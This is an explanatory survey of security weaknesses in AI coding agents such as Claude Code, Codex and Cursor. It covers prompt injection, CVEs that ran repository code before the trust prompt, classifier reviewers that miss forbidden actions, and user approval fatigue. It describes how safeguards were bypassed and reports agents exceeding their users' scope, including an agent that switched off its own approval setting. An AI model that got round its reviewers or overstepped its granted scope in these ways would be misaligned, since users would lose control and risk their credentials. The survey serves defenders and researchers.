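# Security vulnerabilities of AI coding assistants and agents in default configurations

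## AI coding agents and what a default configuration is

An AI coding agent is a system that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a programming task. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and a language model selects the files to open, the lines to change and the commands to run. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. An agent's default configuration is how it is set up after installation, before a user or administrator changes any settings.

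*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides these tools into three generations. From 2020 to 2022, tools such as the first GitHub Copilot suggested code inline as the programmer typed. From 2022 to 2024, chat assistants such as ChatGPT wrote code in conversation. Since 2024, agents have read files, run commands and browsed the web with little supervision. Most of these agents were released later than 2024. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) dates Claude Code to February 2025, Codex CLI to April 2025 and Gemini CLI to June 2025.

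*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that malicious text can mislead an agent into running a command, whereas a chatbot misled by the same text produces a bad answer, which the reader can throw away.

### Model and harness

A language model only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, loads project files and determines which actions need approval. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Every harness is built around a loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which the harness receives a prompt, calls the model, executes the action specified in the model's output, observes the result and repeats the cycle.

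The designs around that loop differ widely, most of all in how they handle safety. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, gives the model a command line and limits only cost and the number of steps. Codex CLI combines written rules for commands, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network a process can reach. Pi, another of the eleven, has no sandbox by design. Its developers argue in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

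A security result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and settings. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) makes the same point about quality in general, noting that a harness update can change which tools are available or when the loop stops while the model stays the same. A finding about "Cursor" or "Claude Code" is hard to use without a version number, and a finding about a bare model is fairly weak evidence about the product built around it.

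### What an agent can reach

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer who starts the tool in a folder gives it access to the files there and to the terminal, meaning any command the developer could run. Terminal access is much broader, because an ordinary program that the developer starts can usually read sensitive files elsewhere in the developer's account. These typically include SSH keys for servers, credentials for cloud services, tokens for publishing packages and the source code of other projects.

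This runs against an old rule of computer security. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a program should have only the privileges its job requires, and that the default should be no access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes that coding agents routinely invert this rule, since they inherit the user's authority over files, credentials and the network when installed.

Harnesses do limit that authority, but the limits can be weaker than they look. When Claude Code asks for approval action by action, it also asks before its file tools access anything outside the starting folder. Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can, unless a sandbox stops it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, hijacked assistants searched the disk for cloud credentials and SSH keys, created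 user accounts and altered the machine's login configuration.

A session can also leave secrets on disk without any attack. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves whatever passes through its tools in a plaintext transcript, so a password that a command prints stays on disk for 30 days by default.

### From opening a folder to the first command

Suppose a developer clones a stranger's repository, perhaps as a take-home task for a job interview, and starts an agent in it. Everything in the folder comes from an outside source, and some of it can take effect before the model processes any of it.

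The harness first gathers information about the project. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI scans the project folder for custom commands, hooks, MCP servers and settings that override the user's own. A hook is an action that the harness performs automatically at a fixed moment, such as the start of a session. An MCP server is a program or remote service that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Some harnesses also run Git, the version-control program, in the background to check the state of the project.

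Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes a vulnerability at this stage, which should be harmless because the developer has not yet agreed to anything. Claude Code ran a routine Git command at startup, and a malicious repository could make that command launch a program of the attacker's choosing. Security researchers call it remote code execution when an outsider can run a program of their choice on someone else's machine. The mistake predates coding agents, since older versions of Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors had a very similar fault.

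The user next sees a trust prompt, which asks whether they trust the project in this folder. Code editors ask this too. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that in Visual Studio Code, the answer determines whether the editor and its extensions may execute the project's code without explicit approval. For a coding agent, a "yes" mainly activates project settings, which are configuration files in the repository that change how the tool behaves there. Until the user trusts the project, Gemini CLI connects to no MCP servers and asks before every tool call, according to Google. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists rules that pre-approve commands among the settings that wait for trust, while rules that forbid commands apply immediately. Pi loads a project's instruction files regardless of the user's answer.

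In headless mode, an agent runs with nobody at the screen to answer prompts, as on a build server. Anthropic notes that some repository content takes effect in these sessions without a dialog.

After the developer accepts the trust prompt, background programs start. A local MCP server is an ordinary process on the developer's machine, and it may begin running as soon as the project opens. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined the period between this acceptance and the developer's first prompt in Codex and Claude Code. In both, code controlled by the repository ran in that period, before the model had responded or the developer had approved a command. Accepting the trust prompt therefore covers far more than permission to read files, and Datadog advises treating it like a decision to run the project's setup script.

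The harness assembles a context for the model from its own instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools and parts of the repository. Many projects keep an instruction file for agents, which the harness includes at the start. It adds source files and documentation later, when the model calls tools to read them. The model then proposes an action, such as running the test suite.

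A setting called the permission mode then determines which actions run immediately, which need approval and which the harness blocks. In a strict mode, the agent waits for the user's approval before most edits and commands. A looser mode may have a second model review them instead, or skip review. If the action is allowed, the command runs with the developer's access rights, and its output goes back to the model, which uses it in the next step.

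Outside material keeps arriving throughout a session in test output, web pages, bug reports and replies from MCP servers. Zhu and colleagues classify these entry points by what the attacker controls: files in the repository, instructions and skills (reusable packages of guidance for an agent), tool interfaces, stored memory, external services, or the user's own input. The permission mode governs only the actions that the model proposes. It does not apply to a program that the harness started earlier by itself, so flaws in startup code need separate treatment from attacks that persuade the model.

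### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. The text can be in a code comment, a project's documentation, a web page or a tool's output, and it need not contain code.

The weakness comes from how a language model takes its input. The harness joins its own instructions, the user's request and the contents of files into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model computes what should come next from the whole sequence. Liu and colleagues identify the root cause as the lack of any structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. Databases had a comparable problem, but programs can now largely avoid it by sending a command and its data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Current language models have no separate channel for data.

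A harness can label text as untrusted. OpenHands, one of the systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, does this by putting markers around text from the repository. Such labels probably help, but they are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. The model's tendency to follow them comes from training, and an attacker can write text that works against it.

Coding agents are harder to protect because their job requires them to follow some of the text they find in a repository. If the contributors' guide says to run the formatter before every commit, the user wants the agent to do so. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can use the same neutral tone to pass off a harmful step as a project requirement. The model has to tell the two apart by judging what the user would want, and even if it is nearly always right, an attacker who tries many wordings can still succeed. Better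 training and filtering can lower the failure rate, but a firm guarantee requires limits on what a misled agent can do.

### What counts as a default weakness

The default configuration varies with the tool's version and how a person runs it. Anthropic states that since Claude Code 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in a mode where a second model reviews most actions, whereas headless runs in recent versions start in the mode that requires approval. The configuration also changes with use. Installing Claude Code creates no settings file, but the first time a user answers a prompt with "don't ask again", the tool creates one containing a standing permission.

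A repository can include its own settings, and in Claude Code these override the user's personal settings. However, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a repository cannot turn on either of the two modes that skip routine approval. Someone who opens a stranger's project without changing any settings is still best counted as running the default configuration, because the repository's settings are the attacker's input.

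"Insecure by default" can refer to different problems. One is that a protection exists but the vendor ships it turned off. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses. They confirmed 205 of the 400 possible pairings, and about half of those 205 were opt-in. A user who knows about this kind of weakness can fix it in a minute, and a vendor can fix it for everyone by changing the default.

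Another is a programming flaw that an attacker can exploit under default settings. Liu and colleagues cite one in Claude Code, listed as CVE-2025-65099 in the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. A malicious configuration file in a project ran code before the trust prompt appeared, even though the developer had typed no prompt, enabled no automatic approval and granted no permission. The remedy is a corrected version of the program.

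The remaining sense of "default" concerns how the model behaves when nobody mentions security. For example, a developer asks for a page where customers can upload a photograph, and the agent writes one that works but accepts any file. The finished product ships with this weakness even though no attacker was involved and the harness worked as designed. Explicit requests for secure code, code review and better training can help with this problem, but a sandbox does not address it.

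Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. Liu and colleagues describe a GitHub Copilot flaw in which hidden text led the agent to change the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. The default setting was safe, but the harness let the agent change it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Vendors' documentation is the best source for a tool's current default settings, but it describes intended behavior and is a poor guide to whether a protection works, as the Git command that ran before the trust prompt illustrates. User studies provide evidence of how people respond to the prompts, which documentation cannot.

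A reported flaw with one working demonstration proves that an attack was possible against a named version, but further demonstrations don't show how often such attacks occur. Counts of reported flaws are also hard to compare across products, because a popular tool with an open reporting programme will attract more researchers.

Experiments measure how often attacks succeed under their own test conditions. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker reached the goal as the study defines it. Liu and colleagues tried 314 malicious instructions on Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102, each time with a poisoned rule file already loaded, and report success rates from 41% to 84%. These rates don't measure how often developers import such a file.

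Turning on one setting, automatic approval, raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6% in a study by Zhu and colleagues. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work, which partly explains why people turn it on. To isolate the effect of settings, the study used the same model, GLM-5.2, in all six harnesses, so the rates are not those of Claude Code or Codex with their makers' own models.

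Results also depend on how a study defines a successful attack and handles approval requests. Some studies count a malicious command as soon as the agent issues it, others check whether the machine's state changed, and others use a language model to judge the transcript. If the tool runs headless and the test harness refuses every approval request, the tool may look much safer than it would in a session with a tired developer who approves them.

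Observations of real use show what attackers do. Datadog describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task that the project contained. The case shows that criminals find this method worth the effort. It can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many developers opened such projects unharmed, and an attack that succeeded unnoticed may never be recorded.

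## What the tools permit by default and how users answer their prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file write and shell command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews these actions instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and later for interactive sessions on every plan. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox without asking for approval, and the user decides whether to allow anything that needs to go beyond the sandbox.

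Because of these changes, a study of how people answered Claude Code's prompts in early 2026 covers a default that most new users no longer encounter.

### The defaults of Claude Code and Codex

The table covers a developer working interactively on their own machine. The Claude Code entries follow Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, and the Codex entries follow OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

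| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 2.1.283 and later; late 2026 | No version stated; June 2026 |
| Reading files | No approval needed, apart from a question at the first read outside the project folder | No approval needed in the workspace |
| Writing files | No approval needed in the project folder, except for protected paths; a second model reviews most other writes | No approval needed in the workspace and temporary folders, except for protected paths; the user approves other writes |
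| Running commands | Read-only commands run at once; a second model reviews most others | Commands run at once inside the sandbox; the user approves those that must leave it |
| Network | A second model reviews network commands and by default allows requests that only read | Off for commands; web search uses a stored index of pages |
| Sandbox | Available for shell commands, as a control separate from the permission mode | On |
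| Trust prompt | Yes; some project settings wait for the answer | In some setups, read-only until the user trusts the folder |
| Automatic approval by a model | On | Off |

Codex also checks whether the folder is under version control. If it isn't, OpenAI recommends read-only access, presumably because the user couldn't easily undo the agent's edits.

In Codex, the folders that hold Git's records and Codex's own project settings are protected paths, which stay read-only even though the agent can write to everything around them. The Copilot flaw described earlier shows why such files need separate treatment.

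Both tools are more permissive about reading than about writing. Claude Code asks before reading outside the project folder, but stops asking permanently once the user agrees to all such reads. OpenAI describes Codex's default limits mainly as limits on writing and network access, and is less definite about reading elsewhere on the disk. Codex's network limit is therefore important, because it leaves a misled agent that finds a password with fewer ways to send it anywhere.

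In auto mode, the second model applies a long list of default rules. It blocks downloading and running code from the internet, sending sensitive data to outside services, deploying to production and overwriting a shared repository's history. It allows the agent to install dependencies the project already declares and to push to most branches of the current repository. The agent may also read the project's environment variable file, which often contains passwords and keys, and send those credentials to the service they belong to.

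### Asking before each action

When the model proposes a command, the harness first checks it against any rules the user has set. A matching rule can allow the command, block it, or require the user's approval. If no rule matches and the command could change something, the harness pauses and shows it to the user, who can allow it once, allow it from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the harness reports to the model that the command did not run, and the model often tries another way to finish the task.

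The argument for this design is that users know what they meant by their request. Someone who asked for a bug fix can see that a command to delete a database is unrelated, whereas a program would have to infer this.

The main drawback of approval prompts is interruption. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a practitioner who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. After another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was now doing something they had meant to forbid. A refusal covers only one action, even though the user may well have intended to rule out the whole approach.

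Users also reduce the number of permission prompts by granting standing permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Anthropic says 5% had allowed every shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so pre-approving one is nearly the same as pre-approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission checks. A large minority of users therefore had much weaker protection than Claude Code's default at the time, and results for the default overstate how well protected they were.

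### An operating-system sandbox with few questions

Codex starts each command in a sandbox, where the command can change files in the workspace but cannot reach the network. If a command needs more access, Codex asks the user for approval to run it outside the sandbox. Codex enforces the sandbox differently on macOS, Linux and Windows, but the user's experience is much the same on all three.

OpenAI describes the principle as letting everyday low-risk actions run without friction and stopping higher-risk ones for review. The strongest security argument for the design is that the sandbox's limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Even if an attacker manipulates the model into running a malicious command, that command cannot open a network connection unless the sandbox has a flaw or somebody approves an exception.

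This design is less convenient when a task needs the network, such as installing a package or calling a test server, because the user must either answer a prompt or loosen the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company doesn't rely on a sandbox alone because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. Codex's sandbox may also not work inside a container such as Docker. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex with full access inside it, but a malicious project could then steal anything the container holds, including Codex's credentials.

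A sandbox also doesn't prevent actions that are within its limits but that the user didn't want. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had given an agent write access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects as well.

### A second model that approves actions

For each action, Claude Code's auto mode first applies explicit rules, although the harness ignores any rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run. Auto mode then allows reads, and most edits inside the project folder, without review. Most of the remaining actions, mainly shell commands, network requests and calls to outside tools, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

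The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to allow the action, it runs; otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before making the final decision. The first stage limits computation, and the second allows most of the harmless actions that the first would have blocked. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

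Anthropic deliberately withholds some information from the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, because an attacker's text usually arrives there. This makes the classifier harder to manipulate but leaves it without some relevant facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier receives a job number but can't check whose job it is.

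Codex has a similar feature that users must turn on. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent stays in the same sandbox, and a reviewer agent decides, in place of the user, on requests to go beyond it. The reviewer rates how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorized it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed, high-risk ones need enough authorization, and the reviewer denies critical-risk ones. Actions inside the sandbox get no review, so the two products' reviewers have quite different jobs.

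#### Anthropic's error rates

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful action (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false block). In Anthropic's tests, the original version of auto mode, which ran on the model Sonnet 4.6, stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

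The 17% is the most informative of these numbers because the cases came from real work, but it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it would have stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

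Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier in response to two weeks of testing, in which the safety organization Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on a set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Apollo designed its attacks to find weak points, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use.

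#### Independent tests

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier external test that found a much higher miss rate, with auto mode missing up to 81% of the actions it should have blocked. In the same test, 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. These gaps are partly by design, since edits in the project folder normally skip review.

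*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The researchers ran Claude Code 2.1.311, Codex 0.164.0 and Qwen Code 0.26.1, an agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, with automatic approval on, so that each tool's own reviewer approved or blocked actions. The agents worked on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, each with a reference answer defining which objects the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. The study found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three reviewers distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones.

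The test was deliberately ambiguous. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. A human reviewer with the same information would probably have approved many of these actions too.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same actions. When the reviewers judged the original requests a second time, their miss rates were between 67% and 92%. With the scope stated, the rates fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex, and false blocks fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents redid the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed a forbidden action. Switching to a stronger reviewing model did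 not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage requests, which the harness treats as a block.

Codex's remaining errors occurred even though the reviewer had the information it needed. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized and medium risk, yet approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly described the damage as small or reversible. These approvals follow from a policy that lets medium-risk actions proceed, so a better model might approve them too.

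The results come from a single set of maintenance tasks with no attacker involved. The scope statements were taken from the reference answers, so they were more complete than what a real user would write. Only Claude Code had automatic approval as its default. Yang and colleagues set Codex to seek approval for changes inside its sandbox, which it doesn't do by default, so the 93% isn't a failure rate for Codex as installed.

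### How much control the designs give users

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines whether better designs are available. It reviews 21 systems, mostly from research papers, that let individual users decide what an agent may do. For each system, it records how users state a policy, how the system turns that policy into internal rules, and how it enforces them while the agent works.

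A review of 21 research systems found three recurring aims. Twelve systems try to spare users effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the request. Eleven express their rules in a formal system, which allows precise reasoning about them. Twelve enforce the rules predictably, without depending on a language model's judgment. None does all three. Saving effort usually means having a model guess or translate what the user wants, which makes it hard to guarantee that the rules are right. Ordinary users also need to change or withdraw permissions later, but only six systems clearly allow this.

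In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each product with a new account, granted it a few permissions, gave it tasks under each available setting, and then tried to withdraw the permissions. The products mostly relied either on frequent questions, which give users control but require constant attention, or on automatic decisions that users could barely see or influence.

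The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when drafting was set to "Needs approval", and the product's log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. They also found no way within the Claude Cowork app to withdraw an old session's folder permission. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser.

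Codex did better because it asked the user by default and had a visible switch for automatic review, although the switch applied to all tools in a session at once. Michael and Roesner treated all five products as closed-source, but OpenAI publishes the default policy of Codex's reviewer in a public repository, so their complaint about transparency applies less to Codex than to the others. Codex was the only coding agent of the five. The findings about the Claude chatbot and Cowork don't apply to Claude Code, where users can turn auto mode on and off.

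### How practitioners say they answer

Salerno and colleagues give the fullest account of how people handle permission requests. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners, two thirds of whom used Claude Code. They then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. They put the questions about permissions to the 107 respondents who had noticed such requests or were not sure whether they had.

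Among these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at only one part of a request, such as the name of the file or the command. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking similar.

Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly everyone was more willing to allow read-only access. Interviewees were also more relaxed when they believed that a sandbox or their employer's safeguards would contain any damage, which is reasonable if those safeguards exist. Several mentioned deadlines as a reason for approving requests without much thought.

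Some of these preferences conflict with the defaults. In the survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read a project's environment file by default, so a developer who would refuse that access may never be asked. After one permission prompt, the agent can also read files across the user's account.

The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, social media and online forums, and the answers are self-reported. People interested in permissions were probably more likely to take part, and people generally like to describe themselves as careful, so the share who read requests properly is likely to be lower than 47.7%. The survey didn't record which tool or settings each person used, so the answers can't be linked to a particular default configuration.

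Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, offer a little supporting evidence from interviews with 15 professional engineers. Some had started restricting their agents' permissions without guidance from their employer or the tool.

Salerno and colleagues also describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated workday. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review actions, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences they would accept. The rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than either alternative, even though people wrote them calmly and without interruptions. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide at the moment of action, and they then approved most of the overreach.

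Zhou and colleagues studied when an agent should ask for confirmation. Their 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than everything at the end, since an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. People seem to mind being consulted only when it happens constantly and about things that don't matter.

### Whether frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading

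Security researchers often claim that people who see too many prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for auto mode, noting that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them. Most requests from a coding agent are harmless, so someone who read each one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they don't click "yes" on everything. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different solution, so the comparison is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

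Anthropic ran a better test by showing people a dangerous request and counting how many refused it. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

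The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random.

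Fatigue also can't be most of the explanation, because around 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared because they were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Developers working on their own machines would probably do better than 13.6%, though it's hard to say by how much. If poor understanding is a large part of the problem, showing fewer prompts will help less than its supporters expect, and prompts that explain a command's consequences might help more.

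Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use to the one in its experiment. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work. The sample also leaves out anything the safety systems missed.

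Many people quite likely approve requests without reading them properly, and pay less attention as the requests repeat. It is much less clear how much showing fewer prompts would help. The only large experiment comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the success of auto mode.

The 89% in that experiment and the 46% that Claude Code's reviewer blocked in the test by Yang and colleagues are compatible because the tasks were so different. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, whereas Yang and colleagues used actions that were wrong only because of a restriction nobody had mentioned. A developer can reduce the second problem by stating in the request what the agent may touch. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

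## Reported flaws: code that runs before the model acts

Besides carrying out the actions the model proposes, a harness starts MCP servers, runs hooks, calls Git to check the state of the project and installs plugins. The permission mode doesn't control these other steps. Security researchers have repeatedly found that an outsider could control what runs during them through a file in a repository or a plugin the user had installed. In these cases the model makes no mistake, and the code often runs before the user has typed a request.

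Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model. They are also more reliable than prompt injection. A model may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, but a harness that starts a program from the repository will normally do so every time. The attacks may also leave little trace. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) warns that clean Claude Code logs don't rule out an attack, since the malicious program starts before the conversation does.

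Harnesses accept settings from repositories so that developers who clone a project automatically get the same agent setup as their teammates, including connections to tools such as databases, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) explain in *Caught in the Hook*. But anyone who can commit to the repository can change those settings, and reviewers tend to treat them as background information and check them less carefully than code. A malicious change can therefore come from a pull request (a proposed change to a project) or a colleague's compromised account, as well as from a stranger's project.

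### Opening a folder in Cursor

Of these flaws, the one in Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, required the least action from the victim. Cursor is based on Visual Studio Code, which lets a project define tasks, such as compiling the code, that can start automatically when someone opens the folder. Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust feature blocks these tasks until the user trusts the project, but Cursor shipped with the feature off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that opening a malicious folder, even just to look around, would run the attacker's task without a prompt and with the developer's access to files and credentials.

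This attack doesn't involve Cursor's AI features. A user could fix the problem by changing one setting, but most would have had no reason to, because Cursor showed no warning that opening a folder could run code.

According to Oasis, Anysphere responded that users can enable Workspace Trust themselves and that the company would soon publish updated security guidance. Oasis doesn't say why Anysphere leaves the feature off. Convenience is a plausible reason, since Visual Studio Code restricts many features in a folder the user hasn't trusted, and people install Cursor mainly for features that act on their code. The Oasis page, last updated in May 2026, still describes Workspace Trust as off by default, but Oasis may not have retested Cursor for that update, so users would do well to check the setting themselves.

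Turning on Workspace Trust wouldn't stop every attack of this kind, since the fake recruiters described earlier persuaded their victims to trust the malicious projects. The prompt mainly protects developers who want to read unfamiliar code without running it, and Cursor's default didn't give them that choice.

### Starting Claude Code in a malicious project

Claude Code had a trust prompt, but several project settings took effect before the user answered it. Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point Research found three of the four flaws below while investigating what a repository's settings file could do.

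In July 2025, researchers reported that a Claude Code project could define a hook that ran a command at the start of a session. When they accepted the trust prompt, the hook immediately opened a calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. The prompt said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they had expected to be asked again, as they were before ordinary shell commands. Anthropic fixed this in August with a more explicit warning that also covered MCP servers.

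#### Running code before the answer

The new warning made it harder to trick someone into accepting, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for an attack that didn't need the user's acceptance. They found that a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers in advance. When they started Claude Code in such a project, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before they had answered it, so an attacker's program would have run even if the user intended to refuse.

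This flaw is CVE-2025-59536. The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), rates its severity as high, at 8.7 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111 by making MCP servers wait for the user's approval, even if the project's settings had approved them in advance.

#### Leaking a key before the answer

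Through CVE-2026-21852, a malicious repository could send a user's API key to an attacker as soon as the user started Claude Code in the repository's folder. The key identifies the account and lets its holder run up charges. Claude Code sends requests to Anthropic's servers, but a project setting could change the address that received them. At startup, Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust prompt.

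MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) rates this flaw at 5.3, or medium. Donenfeld and Vanunu make a good case that the consequences could be worse than that score suggests. Anthropic lets teams store shared files in a workspace, and the researchers found that an attacker with one member's key could read and delete files uploaded by the others. That finding is hard to reconcile with the catalogue entry, which records no effect on any system beyond Claude Code. The practical severity depends on what the account holds, so a team with nothing in its workspace might lose only money.

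Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point, Claude Code now makes no requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa AI instead says the fix prevents project settings from changing the address. Check Point's account is probably more reliable, because its researchers worked with Anthropic on the fixes.

#### Skipping the question

CVE-2026-33068 let a repository suppress Claude Code's trust prompt. MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) explains that Claude Code read the permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt. A malicious project could therefore avoid the prompt by selecting the mode that skips permission checks. The entry gives a CVSS score of 7.7.

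The MCP flaw ran a program by itself, but with this one the attacker still needed the model to do something harmful. The user would have lost both the trust prompt and the later requests for approval as chances to stop it. Anthropic released the fix in version 2.1.53. SentinelOne, a security company, says that Claude Code now shows the trust prompt before it processes a project's permission settings. Adversa AI found that in version 2.1.129, a project requesting this mode also triggers a separate red warning, with "No, exit" preselected.

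#### What the fixes had in common

MITRE classifies the last flaw as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". The description fits all three flaws with CVE numbers, because in each case Claude Code acted on a repository's settings before the user had decided whether to trust the repository.

Claude Code updates automatically by default, so users who kept that setting received the fixes without doing anything. The three catalogue entries include assessments by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation of any of the flaws. CISA made each assessment on the day the entry appeared, so the assessments do not cover later attacks.

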